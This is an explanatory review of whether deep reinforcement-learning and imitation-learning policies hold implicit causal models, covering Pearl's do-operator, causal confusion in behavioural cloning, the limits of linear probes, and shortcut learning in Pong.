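# Implicit Causal Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

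## What it would mean for a policy to hold a causal model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. It learns a policy, a function that maps its observations (and sometimes a goal) to actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, usually with no component labelled as a model of the world. An agent that acts well may still need to know, in some form, what its actions cause. An implicit causal model is causal knowledge that a policy has even though nobody gave it a causal model or explicitly trained it to output one.

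Researchers disagree about whether trained policies have causal models, partly over what the terms mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. This section therefore starts with definitions.

### Agents with and without a model

A model-based agent plans with an explicit component that predicts what the environment will do next. Its designers know where this model is and how it got there, so, as Li and colleagues remark, there is no mystery about it. A model-free agent lacks such a component and instead adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it receives, or learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward to expect after a given action in a given state. The question of whether an agent has an implicit causal model therefore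 arises mainly for model-free agents.

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour, without using a reward. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan and colleagues (2019) call such predictors non-causal because the training procedure does not account for the causal structure of the interaction between expert and environment.

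An online learner acts in the environment and learns from what follows, while an offline learner learns from a fixed dataset, often one produced by someone else's decisions.

### Causal models and the do-operator

The standard formalism comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, set it out for a reinforcement-learning audience. A causal Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes ("parents") to effects, without loops. Each variable Vᵢ comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents, P(vᵢ | paᵢ). Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

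P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

An intervention, do(A=a), sets the variable A from outside. This cuts the arrows into A, since its usual causes no longer have any say in its value. The corresponding formula drops A's own factor and leaves the others alone:

P(v | do(A=a)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables except A, if A has the value a in v; otherwise 0

This is the truncated factorisation. Its substantive assumption is that intervening to set A leaves the remaining mechanisms unchanged. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use umbrellas to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. Open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

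Suppose age affects both whether people exercise (E) and whether they are healthy (H), and exercise also affects health. Half the population is old.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(E=1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P(H=1) with exercise | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(H=1) without exercise | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An observer who records only exercise and health sees a large gap. Of those who exercise, 80% are young, so their rate of good health is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Of those who do not, 80% are old, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is 0.34 lower.

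If everyone is made to exercise, the factor P(E | age) drops out and the age groups return to their population weights, so the figure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If everyone is made not to exercise, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. Exercise therefore causes 0.10 of the observed gap, and the other 0.24 comes from age. Age is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate beyond any effect of one on the other.

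Confounding can also reverse the apparent effect of an action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives treatment 1 to patients below 0.8 on an age scale from 0 to 1, and treatment 0 to the rest. Patients recover if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better. With Δ = 0.2, the clinic's records show 25% of patients recovering on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0, because only the oldest patients received treatment 0. If treatments were assigned regardless of age, 20% would recover on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. A learner that trusted the records would always pick the worse treatment.

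Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels. Association asks what goes with what, P(y | x). Intervention asks what happens if I do this, P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened had I done otherwise, given what I actually did. Schulte and Poupart have a sports example in which the three come apart neatly. A player shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal. The shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2, and a coach can see where the player stands but knows nothing about anyone's health. For a player close to the goal:

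- If the coach sees a shot, the player must be healthy, so the chance of a goal is 1/2.
- If the coach orders a shot, the order carries no news about health, and the chance is 1/4.
- If the player did not shoot and the coach asks what a shot would have brought, the answer is 0, because a player who holds back that close to the goal must be unfit.

The third answer requires a structural causal model, which is somewhat richer than a causal Bayesian network. In this model, each variable is a fixed function of its parents, some of which are unobserved background variables. To get this answer, one uses what happened to update beliefs about the background variables, then makes the intervention, then predicts the outcome.

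### Why acting teaches causal effects

A model-free agent is given none of this machinery. It learns from how much reward followed each action in similar situations. These frequencies belong to the first level, association, but the agent needs answers at the second, intervention. Schulte and Poupart argue that the two levels coincide for an agent learning from its own actions.

By the two formulas above, the ordinary probability of a state of affairs with A=a is its interventional probability multiplied by P(a | paₐ), the probability that the policy picks a given the causes of its choice. If the learner conditions on all those causes, this factor is constant and cancels from the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability, so P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, do(a)).

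In the exercise example, suppose an agent sees each person's age and decides whether that person exercises. Even if it favours the young in the same 0.8 to 0.2 proportion, it still finds a difference of 0.10 within each age group, which is the causal effect. If it discarded the age column, it would find 0.34 again. In the sports example, the player knows their own health and gets 1/2 for both the observational and the interventional question. The two answers differ only for the coach, who doesn't know the player's health.

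The result therefore holds only if the learner's observations include everything that the policy generating the data acted on. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, a later version of the same work, treats the key factor as whether the learning agent could itself execute that policy. Online learners meet this condition, even when they explore at random. Some offline learners also meet it. The Go program AlphaGo did so in its first phase of training, which used records of games by Go masters, because both players in Go can see the full state of the game. If the policy has memory, its past observations are also causes of its actions, so a learner that keeps only the latest observation could reintroduce confounding.

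The observations must also come before the action. If time steps are so coarse that braking and the car's own brake light fall into the same step, the learner conditions on an effect of the action it is trying to evaluate. The policy must also try an action occasionally in a given situation, or the learner has no frequencies from which to estimate the action's effect there.

Under these conditions, a good Q-function contains causal knowledge, but only about how the agent's own actions affect the return. Schölkopf and colleagues classify Q-functions as closer to interventional than to counterfactual quantities because they describe the return given the state and do(action), and they say this is why agents can estimate them from data. This knowledge does not cover hindsight questions such as "I failed to score; what if I had passed?", which Schulte and Poupart show do not reduce to conditional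 probabilities even for an online learner.

### What acting leaves open

Suppose a lever delivers food only while a light is on, and a tone always sounds together with the light. An agent that presses the lever often enough learns that pressing produces food when the light and tone are both present and doesn't when both are absent. These are true causal statements about pressing. But the agent never encounters the light without the tone, so a causal model in which the light makes the lever work fits its data as well as one in which the tone does. A policy that responds only to the tone earns full reward in training but fails when the light comes on without the tone.

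This is consistent with the previous section's argument, which concerns do(action), because the open question here is about do(tone). Features like the tone also occur in ordinary environments. In the video game Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves almost in step with the ball.

In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dispute what they call a popular belief that online learners are immune to causal confusion. The policy that collects the data plays the central role in their analysis. With too little exploration, many algorithms settle on spurious correlations and can then fail catastrophically when test conditions differ slightly from training. This happens even to algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees, which bound how many steps an agent will spend acting badly. The paper's remedy is an exploration strategy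 that tests causal hypotheses by interaction, which can help only if the agent can vary the features separately. If the light and the tone share a switch, for example, the agent cannot separate them by pressing the lever.

An outside tester has more freedom to intervene. *ReCCoVER* (2022) describes a method that builds alternative environments by forcing a chosen feature to a chosen value, which is a do-operation on the environment, and then runs the agent in them. The method flags causal confusion if the agent does badly while another policy, trained on only a subset of the features, does significantly better. This comparison is needed because an agent may also fail if the change makes the task impossible. A human still has to examine the flagged environments and work out which states cause the problem.

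### Recoverable, decodable, used

The sentence "this policy has a causal model" can make at least three different claims, and each needs its own test.

In the weakest sense, a policy holds a causal model if someone who sees only its behaviour can recover from it what causes what. One might offer the policy many goals, note which action it prefers for each, and work backwards to compute the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Some theorems state conditions under which this must succeed. To test a policy, one can carry out the computation and compare the result with the real environment.

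Success on the training task is, by itself, poor evidence that a policy holds a causal model, a problem long familiar to researchers of animal behaviour. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reviews experiments in which capuchin monkeys had to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. A few succeeded after much trial and error, but their persistent mistakes suggested that they did not understand why the successful movements worked. Some chimpanzees picked the correct end of the tube almost at once when the set-up changed, though researchers dispute what that shows.

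A more direct experiment used rats that had learned to associate a light with both a noise and food. The rats searched for food less when their own lever press produced the noise than when the noise came by itself. An animal that distinguishes do(noise) from merely hearing the noise should behave this way, because a noise it made itself is no evidence of the light. The same kind of comparison can be made much more easily with artificial agents.

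A policy's behaviour does not determine the mechanism that produces it. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but that it seems unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Similarly, if a policy were a huge table, one could fully recover the environment's dynamics from its behaviour even though nothing inside the table corresponded to them.

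The knowledge is decodable if one can read it from the network's activations, the numbers that its units take on as it processes an input. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small and typically linear model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the candidate model is the robot's position on a floor plan. By their definition, the network contains that model if a simple function maps its activations to the position.

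The definition rules out trivial successes by requiring that the same kind of simple function fail on both the raw input and the output. Success on the input would mean the network had learned nothing that the data did not already offer, and success on the output would mean the task itself had forced the information to be there. The definition deliberately covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. That is a serious gap for the present question, because reading off where the robot is does not amount to reading off where it would be if the left wheel turned, and only the second is causal knowledge about actions.

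The strongest claim is that the policy uses the knowledge to choose what to do. Testing this requires an activation intervention, which changes the activations to encode a different fact and checks whether the behaviour changes as that fact would require. If an edit moves the vacuum cleaner's encoded position to the far side of the sofa, the motors should respond as they would if it were there. Li and colleagues cite the classic case of a single neuron in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked the sentiment of the text. Fixing it at zero made the network write negative continuations, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones.

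### Why a successful probe does not show use

An accurate probe does not prove that a policy uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons for this. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target, later layers may never use the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise.

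Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the trouble affects plain linear probes as well, and derive the reason. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a regression probe puts on a direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Directions in which the activations hardly vary then have a tiny denominator, so even a faint, accidental covariance with the target earns them an enormous weight. The probe ends up leaning on directions that the network may ignore altogether.

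They tested this on a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that had learned to predict a simple random process, where the right response to any edit is known exactly. The ordinary probe decoded the hidden variable almost perfectly, but edits along its directions barely changed the output. A probe with a suitable penalty had about 40 times the squared error in decoding, but its edits brought the output about 110 times closer to the correct one than the ordinary probe's edits did. The dataset contained every possible short sequence, so sampling noise cannot explain the result. The covariances were real, but the network made almost no use of those directions. On the language model Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as the target, editing along the ordinary probe's direction was no better than doing nothing. If edits along a probe's direction have no effect, the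 network may still use the variable, because the researcher may have found the wrong direction for it.

Probes can also perform poorly on activations that affect a network's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. They compared probes with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, probes read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but swapping the activations changed the answer.

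Even a probe direction that influences behaviour can mislead about which features the behaviour depends on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B and split its direction into finer features. Of the 200 features with the most weight in the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features from this overlap flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between overlapping and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the team chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the order of the effects looks more reliable than the size of the gap.

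None of this makes probes useless. They are cheap, and they suggest where to intervene.

### Two senses of "causal"

"Causal" can refer to what a representation describes or to its effect on the network, and this ambiguity creates a good deal of confusion. Schölkopf and colleagues use "causal representation learning" to mean discovering, from raw data such as pixels, the variables that stand in causal relations in the world. Li and colleagues use "causal world model" to mean a representation that affects the network's own output.

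A representation can play a causal role in a network without correctly describing the causal structure of the environment. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. A network that forecasts births from storks could have a unit that tracks the stork population and drives the forecast. Changing that unit would change the output as predicted, so the unit would pass every test of whether the network uses it. The network would still be wrong about what happens to births if someone released more storks. Conversely, a network could accurately represent its environment's causal structure in a set of units that no later layer reads.

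The do-operator applies in both cases, but to different graphs. The experimenter changes the environment to test for the first sense, as when someone silences the tone in the lever example, and changes the activations to test for the second. A policy that uses a causal model to choose actions has to pass both kinds of test. Even a clean activation intervention cannot, by itself, distinguish such a policy from one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but does not cause the outcome that matters.

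The two can be combined. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network (one that carries a hidden state from step to step) to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They edited its hidden state once to encode a different velocity for one disc, then let the network run for twelve steps without further input. They compared its predictions with the simulator's output when the disc really had that velocity. Edits confined to 4 dimensions of the 192-dimensional state met the criteria they had registered in advance. A similar attempt with positions failed its controls. The network was an explicit world model, and part of its training data consisted of counterfactual trajectories, so the result is limited evidence about model-free policies. The same test design would apply to them, however.

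## Imitation learners that mistake correlates for causes

An imitation learner can base its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them, a problem that de Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification and later work mostly calls causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained by behavioural cloning on camera images of both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which fits the recordings very well but makes it drive badly. An identical network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out has to rely on cues from the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and it drives well.

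### Why error on expert data stays low

The causal graph behind the example spans two time steps. The previous state and the previous action both have arrows into every variable of the current state: the pedestrian's position, the car's speed, and whether the light is on. Arrows also run to the expert's current action, but only from the current variables that the expert responds to, which include the pedestrian's position but not the light.

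The light still correlates with braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The driver was already braking, which turned the light on, and the pedestrian the driver was braking for is usually still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. The previous state and action together are therefore a confounder.

The wrong rule can still predict the expert's actions accurately. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the expert brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame reflects the action in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then fails only when the driver starts or stops braking. It gets the first frame of each stretch wrong, because the light is still off, and the first frame afterwards, because the light is still on. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. Held-out error is just as low, because new recordings of the same driver contain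 the same pattern.

Once the network drives, the light reflects the network's own last action. If the light starts off, the car never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues treat this change of conditions as an intervention on the state. A robust imitator needs p(A | do(X)), the distribution of the expert's actions when someone sets the state from outside. For example, switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that predicts the expert's actions correctly under every such intervention must have the correct causal graph of what the expert responds to.

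Recordings of the expert alone may not be enough to identify which variables cause its actions. A standard test checks whether a variable carries information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide. In MountainCar, a simple control task, every variable carried almost no additional information (under 0.03 bits), including the true causes. The physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine the current state. The test would therefore have identified none of the variables as causes.

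### Adding the previous action to five tasks

To produce the failure deliberately, de Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks: MountainCar, the simulated one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each, the observation included the expert's previous action, which had the same role as the brake light. This action was an extra entry in the list of numbers describing the state for MountainCar and Hopper, and a small symbol drawn on the screen for the games. The learner was given no information about where it appeared. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra entry, and the game images had no added symbol. Both versions used the same network architecture and the same demonstrations, which came from agents trained by reinforcement learning.

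All policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. Policies trained on the original observations earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that also received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower held-out error than the one without it but still scored worse. The extra input made policies worse because they could use it to learn a rule that fitted the recordings at least as well as the expert's real one, but worked only while the expert was choosing the actions.

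Something like this can also happen without a symbol added to the screen. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared driving policies that did and did not see the car's recent path. The policy that saw the path was better at predicting held-out expert actions (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot.

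### Searching for the right graph

The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* has two stages. If the state has n variables, and each either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. One network covers them all. It receives a mask G of n zeros and ones, along with the observation X after the mask has set the excluded variables to zero:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

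Each training example comes with a random mask that determines which variables are included. After training, fixing the mask gives the policy that would be appropriate if only the included variables mattered.

The next stage searches over masks. If the environment provides a reward, the search goes like this:

1. Draw a mask and run its policy for one episode.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts reward from the mask, which gives each variable a weight.
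4. Draw the next mask so that variables with higher weights are more likely to be in it, and repeat.

The search ends with the most probable mask. The regression treats each variable's contribution as separate, so it estimates n weights instead of scoring 2ⁿ graphs. If an expert is available instead of a reward, the method collects states by running the mixture of policies, picks the states on which the candidate policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then favours masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

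On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward-based search identified the correct graph and came close to the original policies' performance within tens of episodes. Expert queries also identified the correct graph on both tasks, but closed only part of the gap in reward. DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels states the imitator visits, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

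Another alternative, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy in the environment against a second network that tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's. It needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, but trained about equally well with and without the previous action in the input. However, *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) found that GAIL policies can still do much worse when test conditions differ from training. With the previous action as a nuisance variable, their average return on Hopper was 579, against 3,506 in the ordinary test. Planning ahead before each action raised it to 1,717.

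Individual pixels in the Atari games are not meaningful variables to include or exclude, so de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code. Compression alone reduced performance somewhat. With the compressed images, the reward-based search matched the unconfounded policy on Pong and UpNDown and improved performance on Enduro, while expert queries did not help on any of the games. When the team randomised the variables that the search had rejected in Pong and redrew the images, the planted digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

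The method works best if each variable in the code stands for one thing. When the team scrambled MountainCar's three variables with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of search, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. Later authors disagree about how much this matters. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) drops the requirement on the grounds that such representations are very hard to learn, and assumes only that each observation dimension keeps its meaning over time. A more basic limitation is that the search needs either a reward or an expert to consult, which pure imitation was meant to avoid.

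### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a failure in which a sequence model that imitates an expert is misled by its own past behaviour. Sequence models predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A model trained on recordings of an expert's actions and observations can also act, by sampling the action it predicts the expert would take. This goes wrong if the expert knew something that the recordings leave out, unlike the brake light, which the imitator observes.

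In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so someone who watches the expert open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. The model has to choose without this information, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. If it then processes its own choice as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. The authors call this self-delusion. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the arrow from the prize's location to the action, so that P(location | do(action)) = P(location).

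The mistake can also outweigh evidence against it. In a variant with invented numbers, one lever pays out with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The recorded expert knows which is better and pulls it 90% of the time. The model initially has no information about which is better. It pulls lever 1 and gets nothing.

| | Own pull treated as the expert's | Own pull treated as an intervention |
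|---|---|---|
| Starting odds that lever 1 is better | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied for the pull | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 1 |
| Multiplied for the missing payout | 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 |
| Resulting odds | 6 | 2/3 |
| Probability that lever 1 is better | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Probability of pulling lever 1 next | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The deluded model has become more confident in the lever after a failed pull. Each further pull multiplies the odds by 9, and a missing payout takes back only a third. Ortega and colleagues ran a similar twenty-round game with more levers, three times with each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs, and in one of them it pulled the same bad lever 19 times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and mostly pulled the best lever by the end of every run.

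The delusion does not arise if the model observes everything the expert acted on. Schulte and Poupart give the same condition for learning from recorded actions. The delusion is negligible if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden information.

Otherwise the training has to change. In what the paper calls counterfactual teaching, the model takes its own action, the expert says what they would have done there, and the model learns to predict the expert's answer. The history shown to the model includes its own action but not the expert's. DAgger uses a similar procedure for a different reason. It deals with unfamiliar states, so it matters less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. The bias from a hidden cause remains no matter how much data there is or how flexible the network is.

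Fixed recordings do not allow this kind of teaching. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a situation with a different hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues leave the offline case as an open problem that can be solved only with assumptions about what is hidden. Some imitators do learn from recordings how to experiment, and Ortega and colleagues do not rule out learning causal strategies this way.

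### When copying occurs in newer systems

A drone-control experiment shows causal confusion unusually clearly. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it completed none of 60 missions. The policy's inputs included the last velocity command. Lee swapped single inputs between frames to see which ones the policy depended on. Swapping the last command changed the output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s, which indicates that the policy was mostly repeating its last command.

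Removing the last command from the inputs did not help, because the retrained policy copied the measured velocity instead. DAgger produced the first successes, on 21.1% of 180 test missions, but more rounds and several targeted fixes did no better. One of those fixes, withholding both the last command and the velocity, mostly ended the copying, but the policy then fitted the expert poorly and completed 13.3% of missions. A separate safety layer that keeps track of obstacles and overrides dangerous commands helped most, raising the best policy's success rate to 52.2% without changing the policy. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between the fixes mean little, but the swap results are unlikely to be due to chance.

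Other recent imitators have the opposite problem. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well each action predicts the next, for both the policy and the expert. Policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the expert, as one would expect if they copied their previous actions. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, were much less predictable because they underused the past. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones roughly tripled the success rate of policies with long histories.

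Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested this remedy on four real-robot tasks that require memory. It clearly helped on two and did little for the others. Simply adding history lowered success from 40% to 25% at putting two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl, and from 11% to zero at searching drawers for a key. Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations by competent operators contain few of the mistakes the robot will make. Their own method shows the policy only a few key past moments selected by a vision-language model, and it succeeded on 65% and 33% of attempts at these two tasks. On a third task, simply adding history worked as well as their method once there were enough demonstrations.

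Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are even more optimistic. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they trained close to 200 policies and found that long histories often did no harm, given enough data and a suitable architecture. They got a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and no special treatment of history. They also note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies. This seems right, and the same uncertainty weakens the Grand Theft Auto evidence, because a policy that gets worse with more history may be copying its past actions or may simply have overfitted. Swapping inputs, as Lee did, can distinguish these explanations in a way that comparing success rates cannot.

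### Confounders that nobody recorded

More demonstrations are not enough if a hidden cause changes between training and use. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) built mazes in which wind pushes a simulated four-legged robot and also disturbs its compass. The expert knows the robot's orientation, but the imitator sees only the compass. When the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, imitators that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. When the wind changed, all four standard imitation methods fell to 0% success in both the medium and large mazes. Versions of the same methods that ignored the compass succeeded 74 to 91% of the time in the medium maze, where the expert managed 88%. In the large maze they succeeded 7 to 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the expert, so ignoring the compass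 did not by itself ensure good performance.

The procedure that excludes the compass needs a causal diagram of the task, which the designers of a simulated maze have but most users would not. De Haan and colleagues' search has to discover which variables to ignore, and it needs rewards or expert answers to do so.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work from recordings alone and rely on assumptions. In their airline pricing example, the expert knows about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data, but doesn't know about the fluctuating operating costs that shift the final price. The recorded action is therefore the expert's intended action plus noise, which also affects later states. A policy cloned from the full history learns part of this noise as if the expert had intended it.

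Their solution relies on the noise fading. If today's noise is independent of anything that happened at least k steps ago, then the old history h₍t−k₎ can serve as an instrument, a variable that is related to the current history but not to the current noise. The method looks for a policy π whose errors the old history cannot predict:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | h₍t−k₎] = 0

In simulated pricing, cloning with or without history earned about as much as acting at random, while this method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k grew, because events from 20 steps ago are only weakly related to the present. The method also requires that the noise simply adds to the action and that the user knows k or an upper bound on it, which generally cannot be confirmed from data.

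### A real dependence in the wrong direction

The correlates that these imitators pick up are real associations, not flukes of small samples. In de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar data, the two variables that caused the expert's next action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it. The previous action, a nuisance variable, carried 0.654 bits, so association alone would not rule it out as a cause.

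A policy that brakes when the brake light is on has therefore learned a real correlation in its data, since P(brake | light on) is high. But braking turns on the light in the car, whereas the policy's computation uses the light to decide whether to brake. The state of the light could be both decodable from such a network and used by it, like the stork count in a forecast of births, even though the policy has the causal structure of driving backwards.

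How accurately a probe decodes a variable can depend on whether it is tested on expert recordings or on the policy's own attempts. Mark and colleagues trained probes to read how many buttons a simulated robot had already pressed while entering a password. The probes did well on held-out expert recordings, but their error was 7.2 times higher on the policy's own attempts when the policy was trained to predict only short runs of actions. Predicting longer runs reduced the factor to 2.9. The team then trained the network explicitly to encode the button count, which the task requires. Probe accuracy rose on expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own attempts, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. A researcher who probed only the expert recordings would therefore have picked the worse policy.

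## Reinforcement learners that rely on shortcuts: Pong, CoinRun and tool use

Reinforcement learners, unlike most imitators, see the results of their own actions during training, but they can still rely on the wrong features. Researchers have found this in video games and, more recently, in a language model that uses tools.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. For *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, where 100% is a perfect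 straight-line relationship. A learner can therefore position its own paddle almost as well by watching the opponent as by watching the ball. The opponent may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In one Pong state they examined, the agent based its choice on the vertical distance between the paddles and largely ignored the ball.

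The team then took agents trained on ordinary Pong and tested them in a version where the opponent is invisible but plays as before. Both the SCoBots and standard pixel-based deep networks fell to the level of random play. In ordinary Pong the deep networks had averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

It was still possible to win the game without seeing the opponent. After the team removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs and retrained them, the SCoBots could play both versions. This remedy requires someone to identify the shortcut first. The team also trained agents with an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and these agents did not rely on the opponent. The second remedy works even if nobody has noticed the shortcut, but someone has to know which feature the agent should use instead.

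### Why playing the game did not correct the mistake

The agent controls only its own paddle. It can send the ball in different directions, but the opponent follows the ball. When the agent scores, the ball gets away from the opponent, but by then it is moving away from the agent, whose position no longer matters. While the ball approaches and the agent has to decide where to move, the opponent's paddle stays close to the ball's height.

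The agent therefore never learns what would happen if someone held the opponent's paddle still. As with the light and the tone in the first section, more practice at the same game cannot teach it this.

The same correlation also misled a program designed to find causal structure. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ball and the paddle remain correlated even when a scene is described as objects. The paper's program, COMET, searches the game's internal memory for equations that predict how each object moves. It correctly found the memory cells that hold the ball's speed, but it also used the ball's vertical speed to explain the movement of the opponent's paddle. It made this error because the two speeds match on the vast majority of steps and the search favours simple equations. The true rule, that the opponent moves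 down if the ball is below it, is more complicated.

Dillies and colleagues propose letting COMET change the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's movement changes directly, or asking a language model which equation makes more sense. Neither correction would need a person to identify the shortcut, but COMET did not yet include either. The first also requires access to the game's memory, which a player doesn't have. The team demonstrated the extracted models on Pong and Freeway but did not train an agent on them, so they have not yet shown that the models lead to the better decisions mentioned in the paper's title.

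### What importance maps missed

An importance map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The Pong agents could not return the ball once the opponent became invisible, but Delfosse and colleagues note that the agents' maps suggested sound reasons for their choices. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at them would probably conclude that the agent was following the ball and trying to hit it past the opponent.

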